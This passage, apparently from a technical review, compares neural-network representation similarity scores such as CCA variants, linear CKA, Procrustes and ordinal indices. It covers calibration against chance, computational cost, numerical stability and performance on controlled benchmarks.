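This objection matters more when a researcher needs the exact value, as when comparing brain recordings with few neurons, than when the question is whether a similarity exceeds chance. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, calibrated CKA also agreed closely with an existing bias-corrected version of CKA. The distance that Xiong and colleagues recommend depends on the size of each direction, so it cannot replace CCA when a researcher wants linear invariance.

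### What calibration did to claims of convergence

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network processes images and the other text. Larger networks usually have wider layers, so width could explain part of the trend.

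Larger models also have more layers. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. There are 144 pairs of layers to compare between two 12-layer models and 2,304 between two 48-layer models, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by accident. Calibrating each pair separately does not correct this. Gröger and colleagues instead applied each shuffle to all the layers of a model at once, recorded the highest score across the pairs, and set the threshold from these maxima.

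They repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The widest representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, far beyond the point where plain CCA gives every pair of representations a score of 1. For each score, they calculated how strongly it correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
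|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared nearest neighbors, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models because each shuffle takes longer to compute. On that set, SVCCA also lost its upward trend after calibration.

The scores based on nearest neighbors kept their trend almost unchanged. They measure how many of an input's closest neighbors in one representation are also among its closest neighbors in the other. The representations of more capable models were more similar in which inputs are close together, but not in how close they are. A version of CKA sensitive only to very short distances fell to about zero after calibration. Comparisons between video and language models followed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues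 therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighborhoods rather than a shared overall geometry.

All 204 pairings of vision and language models were significantly more similar than chance, on the global scores as well as the local ones, so the result does not show that the models share only local neighborhoods. The evidence that global similarity grows with capability did weaken. Linear CKA kept about half of its correlation, but the same language models recur in many of the pairings, so 204 overstates the independent evidence. Bias-corrected CKA gives the clearest evidence against global convergence, since it showed a trend of 0.65 before calibration and none afterward. The earlier trend may have appeared because the bias correction accounts for width but not for the search over layers.

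Other researchers have started to use the method. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same shuffles and thresholds to every measure it compares.

### Scoring on held-out inputs

Another remedy is to find the canonical weights on one set of inputs and compute the correlations on a second set. Accidental correlations in the first set do not recur in the second, so the correlations between unrelated representations average zero there. In the running example with 100 columns on each side, CCA would find the shared column a exactly, and the correlations of the other 99 pairs would average zero. The mean would be about 0.01, as it is with unlimited inputs, and noise columns would no longer raise the score.

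But they can also make it too low. In the running example the match is perfect, so the weights for a have no error. Suppose instead that X is a single neuron, one neuron in Y correlates with it at 0.5, and the rest of Y is noise. With one neuron on one side, CCA is the same as ordinary linear regression, and standard formulas give the approximate results for weights fitted on 1,001 inputs.

| Neurons in Y | True correlation | On the inputs used for fitting | On held-out inputs |
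|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

On the inputs used for fitting, the noise neurons make the correlation too high because their weights fit chance patterns. On new inputs, those weights only add noise to the prediction, so the correlation is too low. The true value here lies between the two, and the gap between them shows how much the number of neurons is distorting the result. A low held-out score alone might mean that the representations share little or that there were too few inputs to find what they share.

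Shuffling tests whether any relation exists, and it uses every input for the fit. Held-out scoring measures how well the fitted directions generalize to new inputs, which someone needs to know before using them to translate between two models.

The width theorem also applies to held-out scores. A held-out score is a function of the table that stacks the fitting inputs and the held-out inputs, so if it were invariant to every invertible linear transformation, it would be the same for all sufficiently wide representations. In practice, when a layer has more neurons than fitting inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the software has to pick one. It may choose the smallest weights, add a ridge penalty, or keep only the largest principal components. Each of these rules favors directions with high variance, so CCA can handle very wide layers only by giving up some of its invariance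 to rescaling.

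## What whitening costs to compute

Papers differ on whether CCA is fast because they compare it with different methods. Raghu and colleagues presented SVCCA in 2017 as fast to compute, but they were comparing it with methods that train an extra network for every pair of layers. Any score built from a few matrix operations is fast by that standard. *MIPIC* (2026), which describes a way to train embeddings that remain useful when shortened, calls CCA computationally demanding for very wide layers and recommends CKA as more efficient. How much computation CCA takes relative to linear CKA depends mostly on which summary of the canonical correlations one wants, and much less on the whitening.

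### Counting multiply-adds

The usual unit for counting this computation is the multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. If a layer has p neurons, XᵀX has p² entries, each a sum of n products, so forming the matrix takes np² multiply-adds. Linear CKA needs XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY, and computing their norms takes almost no further computation. CCA starts with the same three products and divides them by n − 1 to get the covariance matrices.

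Suppose a study uses 10,000 inputs and both layers have p = 4,096 neurons, a common width for language models with about 7 billion parameters. Each of the three matrix products takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds, for a total of 5.0 × 10¹¹. The extra work in CCA grows with p³, which is 0.7 × 10¹¹ here, and does not depend on the number of inputs.

The cheapest summary is R²_CCA, which we can compute with the Cholesky factorization. This writes a covariance matrix as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. If Σxx = LxLxᵀ and Σyy = LyLyᵀ, then multiplying X by Lx⁻ᵀ whitens it. The matrix Lx⁻¹ΣxyLy⁻ᵀ therefore has the same singular values as M, the canonical correlations. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries, and therefore

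R²_CCA = ‖Lx⁻¹ Σxy Ly⁻ᵀ‖_F² / p₁.

This formula gives the average squared correlation without finding the individual correlations. We can check it by hand on the version of the two-neuron example where the second neuron of X is the sum of the original two. Σxx has rows (9, 9) and (9, 10), and Σxy has rows (2.4, 0) and (2.4, 1). The Cholesky factor Lx has rows (3, 0) and (3, 1). To apply its inverse to Σxy, we divide the first row by 3, which gives (0.8, 0), and subtract three times that from the second row, which leaves (0, 1). Ly is diag(1, 2), so applying its inverse halves the second column and gives diag(0.8, 0.5). The squared entries add up to 0.89, and half of that is 0.445, as before.

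Each Cholesky factorization takes p³/6 multiply-adds and each application of an inverse factor takes p³/2, by the standard counts for dense matrices. The total for both layers is 4p³/3, or 0.9 × 10¹¹. R²_CCA therefore takes about 18% more arithmetic than linear CKA in this example.

Mean CCA requires the correlations themselves, and finding the singular values of a p × p matrix adds roughly another 4p³/3. Finding the canonical directions as well, for instance to translate between two models, requires the full singular value decomposition, which takes around 10p³.

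| Score | Work after forming the products | Total multiply-adds, × 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Norms only | 5.0 |
| R²_CCA | Two Cholesky factors, two substitutions | 5.9 |
| Mean CCA | The same, plus singular values | 6.9 |
| CCA with all directions | The same, plus singular vectors | 13.2 |
| Procrustes similarity | Singular values of XᵀY | 2.6 |

Procrustes has the lowest count because it needs only one of the three products. However, standard programs for computing singular values spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, while matrix products spend more of theirs on arithmetic. The scores that need a decomposition therefore take longer than expected from the counts in the table.

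SVCCA decomposes each layer before comparing them. Decomposing a 10,000 × 4,096 table directly takes about 9 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds per layer, more than an entire CKA comparison. Computing the principal directions from the covariance matrix instead roughly halves this. The later steps take little compute if a few hundred directions hold 99% of the variance.

For a single pair of layers, none of these differences matters much. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 7 × 10⁹ multiply-adds per token, so running it on 10,000 one-token inputs takes more than 100 times as much arithmetic as computing R²_CCA from the resulting activations.

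### Whitening each layer once

Many studies compare every layer with every other. Whitening involves only one layer at a time, so a program can whiten each layer once, store the result Qx in place of X, and reuse it in every comparison. For each layer this takes one covariance matrix, one Cholesky factorization and one substitution, about 2.6 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds in the running example. Each pair then needs only the product QyᵀQx and the sum of its squared entries. Linear CKA also needs one product per pair, once the program has stored ‖XᵀX‖_F for each layer.

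Comparing all 4,950 pairs among 100 layers takes about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds with linear CKA and 8.6 × 10¹⁴ with R²_CCA, a difference of 1%. Mean CCA takes 13.1 × 10¹⁴ and Procrustes 12.8 × 10¹⁴, because both need new singular values for every pair. Whitening can also be reused when estimating a null baseline by shuffling. Reordering the inputs of Y does not change its covariance matrix, so 200 shuffles require no further whitening.

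Linear CKA can also be computed from XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the n × n matrices of inner products between inputs. Each matrix takes n²p multiply-adds. For one pair of layers, this form takes less computation than the three p × p products if 2n²p is less than 3np², which means fewer than 1.5 inputs per neuron. With 10,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, it takes somewhat more, at 8.2 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds. But once the n × n matrices exist, comparing two layers takes only n² multiply-adds, or 10⁸. All 4,950 comparisons, including computing the matrices, take about 4 × 10¹³, a twentieth of the earlier total.

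The drawback is memory use. Each matrix has 100 million entries, which take up 400 megabytes in single precision, so 100 layers need 40 gigabytes. With a million inputs, a single matrix would take up 4 terabytes, so only the p × p form is practical.

The same method works for R²_CCA, using QxQxᵀ and QyQyᵀ, and takes about 7 × 10¹³ multiply-adds in total. It doesn't work for mean CCA or Procrustes, because they add up singular values rather than their squares, and no entry-by-entry formula gives that sum. In large studies, then, the scores that take the most computation are those that require singular values for each pair, whether or not they involve whitening.

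There are also faster algorithms that find only the leading canonical pairs of large data sets, and *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* cites several from 2016. They are suitable for finding the strongest shared directions, but a mean over all the correlations requires the weak ones too.

### A Fourier shortcut for convolutional layers

The p³ term becomes prohibitive in convolutional layers. Raghu and colleagues count positions as extra rows when X and Y are versions of the same layer, such as one layer at two stages of training, because matching positions receive the same patch of the image. They flatten each layer when comparing two different layers, because the patches do not correspond. A flattened layer with 64 channels at 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 units. Its covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries, which fill 34 gigabytes in double precision, and p³ is 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

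The shortcut begins with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's 32 × 32 map as a combination of 1,024 wave patterns, each with its own spatial frequency. The transform is linear and invertible, so the canonical correlations stay the same. If the images have no preferred position, the covariance between two units depends only on the displacement between them, wrapping around at the edges of the map. A covariance matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and the Fourier transform makes every circulant matrix diagonal. Activity at one frequency is then uncorrelated with activity at any other, both within a channel and between channels.

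This leaves 1,024 separate blocks, one per frequency, each holding the 64 × 64 covariances among the channels. A program can run CCA on each block and pool the correlations. The cubic term in the computation falls from 65,536³ to 1,024 × 64³, a reduction by a factor of 1,024², or about a million. The covariance matrices take 1,024 times less computation to form and 1,024 times less memory to store.

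The shortcut also reduces the number of images required. With 10,000 images, the flattened layers are too wide for CCA to be informative, but each Fourier block has only 64 dimensions, so its null baseline for R²_CCA is about 0.006. The assumed symmetry rules out most chance correlations.

Raghu and colleagues prove that the result is exact under two assumptions. The first is that every layer below the ones compared is a convolution or pooling layer with circular boundaries, so a filter that runs off the right edge of the image continues at the left. The second is that the data set contains every shifted copy of every image. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, and photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom. Raghu and colleagues found that natural images typically show the necessary symmetries even without the shifted copies. When the symmetries hold only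 roughly, the method ignores some covariance between frequencies and approximates CCA. The two layers must also have the same height and width for their frequencies to match one to one.

### Rounding errors and near-copies

Operation counts don't include rounding error. Whitening divides the data along each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so it magnifies any error in directions where the data hardly vary. The usual measure of this risk is the condition number, the largest singular value of X divided by the smallest.

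In exact arithmetic, CCA is invariant to more transformations of the features than linear CKA is, although *MIPIC* describes CCA as sensitive to simple transformations. Kornblith and colleagues, whom *MIPIC* cites, make the narrower point that small perturbations can change the result of CCA when the condition number is large.

For example, let a and b be perpendicular columns of length 1, and let X have two nearly identical neurons, a and a + 0.0001b. In exact arithmetic, the covariance matrix XᵀX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.00000001). Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so the last entry rounds to 1. The matrix then loses the direction b, which the activations still contain, and becomes singular, so the Cholesky factorization fails.

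Forming XᵀX squares the condition number, which in the example rises from about 20,000 to about 400 million. One way to avoid this is to factor X itself as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1 and R has zeros below its diagonal. In the example, this factorization subtracts the first neuron from the second and recovers b to about three digits, even in single precision. Kornblith and colleagues use it to compute CCA, obtaining the canonical correlations as the singular values of QxᵀQy. For the 10,000 × 4,096 table, forming Q takes about 2.9 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds, only slightly more than whitening by Cholesky.

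Double precision, with about 16 digits, is the other remedy. Many graphics processors run it several times more slowly than single precision, and some dozens of times more slowly. Linear CKA rarely needs it, since losing a direction with a hundred-millionth of the variance barely changes the score. On these processors, whitening can therefore add much more computing time than the 18% figure from the operation count.

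Neither remedy helps if the activations were already rounded when they were stored. Large models often store them in a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, which can change each value by up to 0.4%. If the activations vary much less than that along some direction, the stored variation there is mostly rounding error, which whitening then amplifies.

Truncation, as in SVCCA, and the ridge penalty both protect against these problems, but the user has to choose the threshold or the penalty. Trying many penalties can take little extra computation. After one decomposition of each layer and one product for the pair, changing the penalty in Kornblith and colleagues' formula for canonical ridge only changes the weights of the p² overlaps between directions. In the running example, trying twenty penalties adds about 3 × 10⁸ multiply-adds. Cross-validation takes a lot of computation because each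 split of the data needs its own decompositions.

### Batches and extra inputs

Researchers often save memory by computing a score on small random batches of inputs and averaging the results. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) found that SVCCA and PWCCA were too unstable for this. Their image network had 512 dimensions, and they used batches of 100 or 1,000 images. A batch of 100 is too small for whitening because it has fewer images than the network has dimensions. With batches of 1,000, neurons that nearly duplicated one another still made the results vary between batches, and the software sometimes failed to converge. The researchers left both scores out of three of their experiments.

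The difficulty comes from averaging the scores, and adding up the covariances instead avoids it. XᵀX is a sum over inputs, so a program can process one batch at a time, add its contribution to running totals for XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY, keep the column sums for centring, and whiten once at the end. This gives the score for the full data set, apart from rounding. For two layers of 4,096 neurons each, the three totals take about 400 megabytes in double precision, however many inputs there are. Averaging batch scores would also retain the null baseline of a single batch, no matter how many batches are averaged. For R²_CCA with 512 neurons and 1,000 images per batch, that baseline is 0.51.

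Because of the same bias, the largest computational burden of whitening in wide layers is the need for more inputs. In the running example, with 4,096 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the null baseline of R²_CCA is 0.41. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 41,000 inputs, which quadruples both the computation for the matrix products and the number of times the networks have to run. The baseline of linear CKA is already near 0.005 with 10,000 inputs if most of the variance lies in about 50 directions. When the extra inputs are included, R²_CCA takes about four times as much computation as linear CKA, rather than 1.18 times. A researcher can subtract the known baseline instead of collecting more inputs, but the corrected score is less precise.

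### Measured running times

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) timed each comparison in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity scores, on 14 network architectures. The table gives the average seconds per comparison for five of these architectures. BERT and SmolLM2 are language models, and the others process images.

| Score | BERT | SmolLM2 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
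| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.42 | 5.2 | 110.4 | 0.74 |
| Procrustes | 0.79 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| SVCCA | 3.1 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 23.0 | 9.4 |
| PWCCA | 3.9 | 19.7 | 1.2 | 26.4 | 6.8 |
| RSA | 8.5 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 60.5 | 17.0 |

On the language models, PWCCA took 34 to 47 times as long as linear CKA, far more than the operation counts predict. Procrustes does no whitening and has a lower operation count than linear CKA, yet it took five to seven times as long as linear CKA, which suggests that decompositions account for much of the difference. The timings for GULP, a score based on ridge regression, are consistent with this explanation. Its formula inverts both covariance matrices but does not require the canonical correlations. GULP took 1.0 second on BERT, about a quarter of PWCCA's time, and 3.5 seconds on SmolLM2, about a sixth. The benchmark did not include R²_CCA computed by Cholesky factorization.

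On the ResNets, by contrast, linear CKA took more than four times as long as PWCCA. Linear CKA took under a second on the vision transformers, which processed images from the same two collections, so the size of the collections can't explain its slowness on the ResNets. Differences in hardware may have contributed, since Klabunde and colleagues did not run all the comparisons on the same machine. They also averaged over data sets of different sizes and describe the times as broad estimates. The times are precise enough to distinguish seconds from minutes, but too rough to show whether one score is twice as fast as another.

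All the CCA variants, including PWCCA, were much faster than two scores based on topology. Those two scores, which compare the shapes of the point clouds, took 164 and 287 seconds per comparison on BERT.

### Sampling comparisons between distances

Ordinal scores avoid large matrices. The Triplet Similarity Index of Soares and colleagues is the share of all input triplets A, B and C for which two representations agree on whether B or C is closer to A. The Quadruplet Similarity Index measures how often they agree on whether A is closer to B than C is to D. If ties are negligible, unrelated representations average 0.5 on both indices, whatever the width or the number of inputs.

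A program can calculate the index exactly without checking all of the roughly n³ triplets. For each input A, it sorts the other inputs by their distance from A in one representation and counts how many pairs are in the opposite order in the other representation. This takes on the order of n² log n steps. The program also needs the distance between every pair of inputs, which takes about as much computation as the n × n matrices in the second form of linear CKA, so the exact index saves little computation in a wide layer.

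The large saving comes from random sampling. To get within ε of the exact index with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to check

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

triplets, rounded up. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, that is 18,445 triplets, whether the data set has ten thousand inputs or ten million. Each triplet requires two distances in each representation. With 4,096 neurons the whole estimate takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiply-adds, some 1,700 times fewer than linear CKA on 10,000 inputs. Reducing the error to 0.001 multiplies the work by 100, which leaves it about 17 times cheaper.

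Soares and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing a vision transformer before and after training on CIFAR-10. Averaging existing scores over batches of 100 images gave errors between 0.01 and 0.1. The sampled ordinal scores approached their exact values as the number of samples grew, and their errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those from batch averaging for a comparable amount of computation.

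In another test, they moved 2% of the inputs far from the rest in one of two otherwise identical representations. The triplet index stayed around 0.94 or higher, as their theory guarantees, while linear CKA fell almost to zero because the displaced points dominated the variance. SVCCA and PWCCA declined less than CKA.

In a third comparison, Soares and colleagues measured the agreement between images and text labels in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match the two. The ordinal scores rose with model size, as accuracy did, but linear CKA dropped for the largest model, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions instead of 512. They attribute the drop to the change in width. But extra width normally raises linear CKA, and they used a version corrected for that bias, so the drop probably has another cause.

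Ordinal scores depend on distances, so rotation and overall scaling do not change them, but other invertible linear maps can. A researcher who wants linear invariance could whiten both representations and then sample triplets. Whitening two layers of 4,096 neurons on 10,000 inputs takes about 5 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds, which would be nearly all the computation. This method would also fail on very wide layers, because once a centred representation of n inputs has n − 1 independent directions, whitening places all the inputs the same distance apart and every triplet is a tie.

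## Which scores pass controlled tests

Nobody knows the true similarity between two trained networks, so researchers test similarity scores by constructing cases in which they are confident that one pair of representations should score higher than another. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. In the first, researchers train groups of networks differently and require higher scores within groups than between them. In the second, they measure how differently two networks behave and require the score to reflect that difference. Both tests rest on an assumption about which differences matter, and CCA and linear CKA differ in that same assumption. Klabunde and colleagues add that researchers have often proposed a new score together with a new criterion for judging it.

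### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues introduced the best-known test alongside linear CKA in 2019. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often it was at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time and R²_CCA 10.6%. The network has nine layers before its output, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, at 1.4%, so it must have systematically scored the wrong layers as more similar.

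Kornblith and colleagues ran the same test on their ten translation Transformers, whose encoders each have 12 sublayers. They recorded activations at four points in each sublayer: after normalizing the input, after multiplying each channel by its learned factor, after the attention or feed-forward operation, and after adding the result back to the input. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. The Gaussian version of CKA replaces inner products with a function that decreases with the distance between inputs.

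| Score | Convolutional network | Transformer, normalized | Transformer, scaled | Transformer, after operation | Transformer, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, medium width | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| R²_CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
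| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Regression R² | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

On the Transformers, every score did far better than the 8% expected from guessing, and R²_CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The paper's claim that CKA, unlike CCA, reliably identifies corresponding layers therefore holds only for the convolutional networks.

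Width relative to sample size probably explains much of the contrast. All the Transformer's sublayers are equally wide, and Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens. At the design's standard widths of 512 or 1,024, the R²_CCA expected by chance is about 0.01 for every pair of sublayers. In the convolutional network, the first two layers have 16,384 columns each if flattened, while the last two convolutional layers have 2,304 each. On the 50,000 training images, one of these later layers would score 0.33 by chance against an early layer of another copy, but 0.05 against the matching layer of that copy.

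Chance correlations may not fully explain the failure, because Kornblith and colleagues tried several truncation thresholds for SVCCA and none recovered the layer structure. Part of the failure would remain even with unlimited images. The network's last hidden layer averages each channel of the preceding layer over all positions, so its 64 columns are linear combinations of that layer's 2,304. The 2,304 columns can therefore predict anything in another network at least as well as the 64 can, and R²_CCA cannot rank the averaged layer above the one before it, whatever the networks have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends calibration against shuffled inputs, which would correct the unequal baselines but not this nesting. R²_CCA's answer is acceptable if the question is whether a layer's content is linearly available elsewhere, but it is scored as an error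 in the layer-matching test.

Factors other than whitening can also make layers hard to match. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and matched their blocks using the 10,000 test images.

| Score | ResNet-18, 8 blocks | Vision transformer, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
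| Linear CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |

PWCCA was right one time in eight and one time in twelve, the same as choosing one block every time. Flattening would give most of these blocks more columns than there were images, which would be enough to make PWCCA fail. But Procrustes, which does no whitening, also did poorly, and linear CKA lost most of its advantage on the vision transformers.

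### Following changes in behavior

Layer matching does not measure how the networks behave. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a score should respond to changes that affect a network's behavior (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity).

The first specificity test compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. Under linear CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Under Procrustes, the difference in depth outweighed the difference in initialization only when layers were four or five apart.

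To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. The probe was 80% accurate with all the components, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the deletion as detected once the representation was further from the original than two copies with different random starts typically are from each other.

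| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA's good result depends on counting the deleted directions as correlations of zero. The reduced representation spans part of the original subspace, so every remaining canonical correlation is 1, and the score would not otherwise fall. Mean CCA, which usually divides the sum of the correlations by the smaller width, would stay at 1 no matter how many directions were deleted.

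Ding and colleagues then combined both requirements into a single measurement. They collected many representations, used the most accurate one as a reference, and measured how far each of the others was from it in accuracy and in similarity. With a good score, ranking the representations by either distance should give nearly the same order. The table shows the rank correlations for language models.

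| What varied | Measure of behavior | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, layer | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start, layer | Probe on sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start, deleted components | Probe on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
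| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes had the highest average, 0.58 compared with 0.56 for linear CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Ding and colleagues favored it for its consistency, since it came first in only one of the six comparisons but was usually close to the best. PWCCA did far better than mean CCA and R²_CCA, but Ding and colleagues could not compute it on image classifiers because the layers had more neurons than there were images. None of the scores followed accuracy well when both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied.

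The specificity test treats sensitivity to the random seed as a fault, but in the experiment with misleading sentences, that sensitivity carried information about behavior. The experiment used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different random seeds. They had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but on sentences that defeat a simple strategy based on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The similarity scores reflected these differences in accuracy even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary sentences. PWCCA reflected them best and linear CKA worst, with statistically significant gaps at most layers.

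Balogh and Jelasity repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests with two image architectures on three datasets. PWCCA was more sensitive than linear CKA in four of the six cases and less specific in all six, which broadly matches the earlier results. Procrustes no longer looked like a safe compromise, because its rank correlation in the specificity test ranged from 0.99 for ResNets to nonsignificant for vision transformers, both on photographs of house numbers.

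### Moving a few points

Linear CKA fell almost to zero when Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of the inputs, and even a single input can have this effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens when some inputs move away from the rest. Suppose that two representations are identical except that one input has moved a distance c in some direction. As c grows, linear CKA between them approaches

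‖x‖² √D / ((n − 1) m),

where x is the input's original centred activation vector, m is the average squared length of all n vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions that also determines linear CKA's null baseline. With 10,000 inputs, a D of 10 and an input of average length, the limit is about 0.0003, although 9,999 inputs have not moved.

CCA is much more robust to this change. Moving an input in one direction alters only the composite neurons that give weight to that direction. The p − 1 independent composites that give it no weight are the same in both representations, so at least p − 1 canonical correlations are still 1. With 100 neurons, R²_CCA therefore cannot fall below 0.99. The same argument applies when a whole group of inputs moves together. This bound can fail for SVCCA if the displacement is so large that the new direction accounts for more than 99% of the variance,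 because SVCCA then keeps only that direction.

Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer's responses to 10,000 training images from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the responses to one class further from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. Linear CKA between the original and altered representations dropped almost to zero, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the response to just one image had the same effect, but only when it was moved very far.

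High scores can also be misleading. In the early layers, linear CKA was fairly high between a network trained on true labels, one trained on random labels and one with no training. Yet the filters in these layers looked very different, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful. CCA can also give misleadingly high scores in a wide first layer.

Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Its accuracy started at 85.9% and was 85.4% both after they made the first and last layers similar and after they made all the layers dissimilar. It was 85.5% when they shaped the grid of scores between layers into a picture of a Christmas tree. When they made all the layers similar, training had moved part of one class far from everything else, as their theorem would suggest.

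They did not try to manipulate CCA or Procrustes, so the experiment does not show that these scores are harder to manipulate. They also note that such changes will never arise in many studies. They urge caution mainly with networks whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as models downloaded from the internet, and recommend using several scores.

### The ReSi benchmark

The broadest comparison is ReSi, the benchmark whose running times appeared above. It uses seven datasets of graphs, text and images, and its six tests require a score to do the following:

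- follow differences in accuracy between networks that differ only in their random seed;
- follow differences in those networks' individual predictions;
- separate networks trained with different shares of random labels;
- separate networks that rely to different degrees on a planted hint, such as a colored dot that reveals an image's class;
- separate networks trained with different amounts of distortion in their data;
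- give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in the same network.

Averaged over the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a score based on shared nearest neighbors, was best for images. Procrustes ranked in the top half throughout. PWCCA and SVCCA, the only CCA-family scores tested, were in the weaker groups overall, as were scores based on topology and simple statistics. Klabunde and colleagues recommend neither PWCCA nor SVCCA as a general choice for any of the three domains.

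In each cell of the next table, the first number is for the language model BERT on sentences from film reviews, and the second is for the image classifier ResNet18 on 100 classes from ImageNet. The tests on accuracy, predictions and layer order use rank correlations. The other three measure how well the score separates the groups, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0.3 for guessing among three groups of five networks.

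| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 |
| Predictions | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 |
| Planted hints | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 |
| Distorted data | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 |
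| Layer order | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 |

PWCCA separated the groups of ResNets well but did no better than chance on BERT. Sample size may again be part of the reason. The film-review set has 872 sentences and BERT's last layer has 768 neurons, so the null baseline of R²_CCA is 0.88. For ResNet18, with 512 neurons and 5,000 images, it is 0.10. Linear CKA also did worse on BERT in these three tests, so the BERT groups were probably harder to tell apart by any method.

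The pattern differs for layer order, where PWCCA is perfect on BERT and nearly useless on ResNet18. Layers of a ResNet produce maps of different sizes, which Klabunde and colleagues shrank to a common size. For scores that need more rows than columns, they then counted positions as extra rows and kept only some of them. They call this procedure suboptimal, so the way they prepared the data may partly explain the low result.

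On one graph network, PWCCA again ordered the layers perfectly, but it scored only 0.43 in the test with planted hints, where SVCCA scored 0.93 and linear CKA scored 1.00. In some other graph cases, PWCCA returned no score because its standard code produced negative eigenvalues for a covariance matrix, which is impossible in exact arithmetic.

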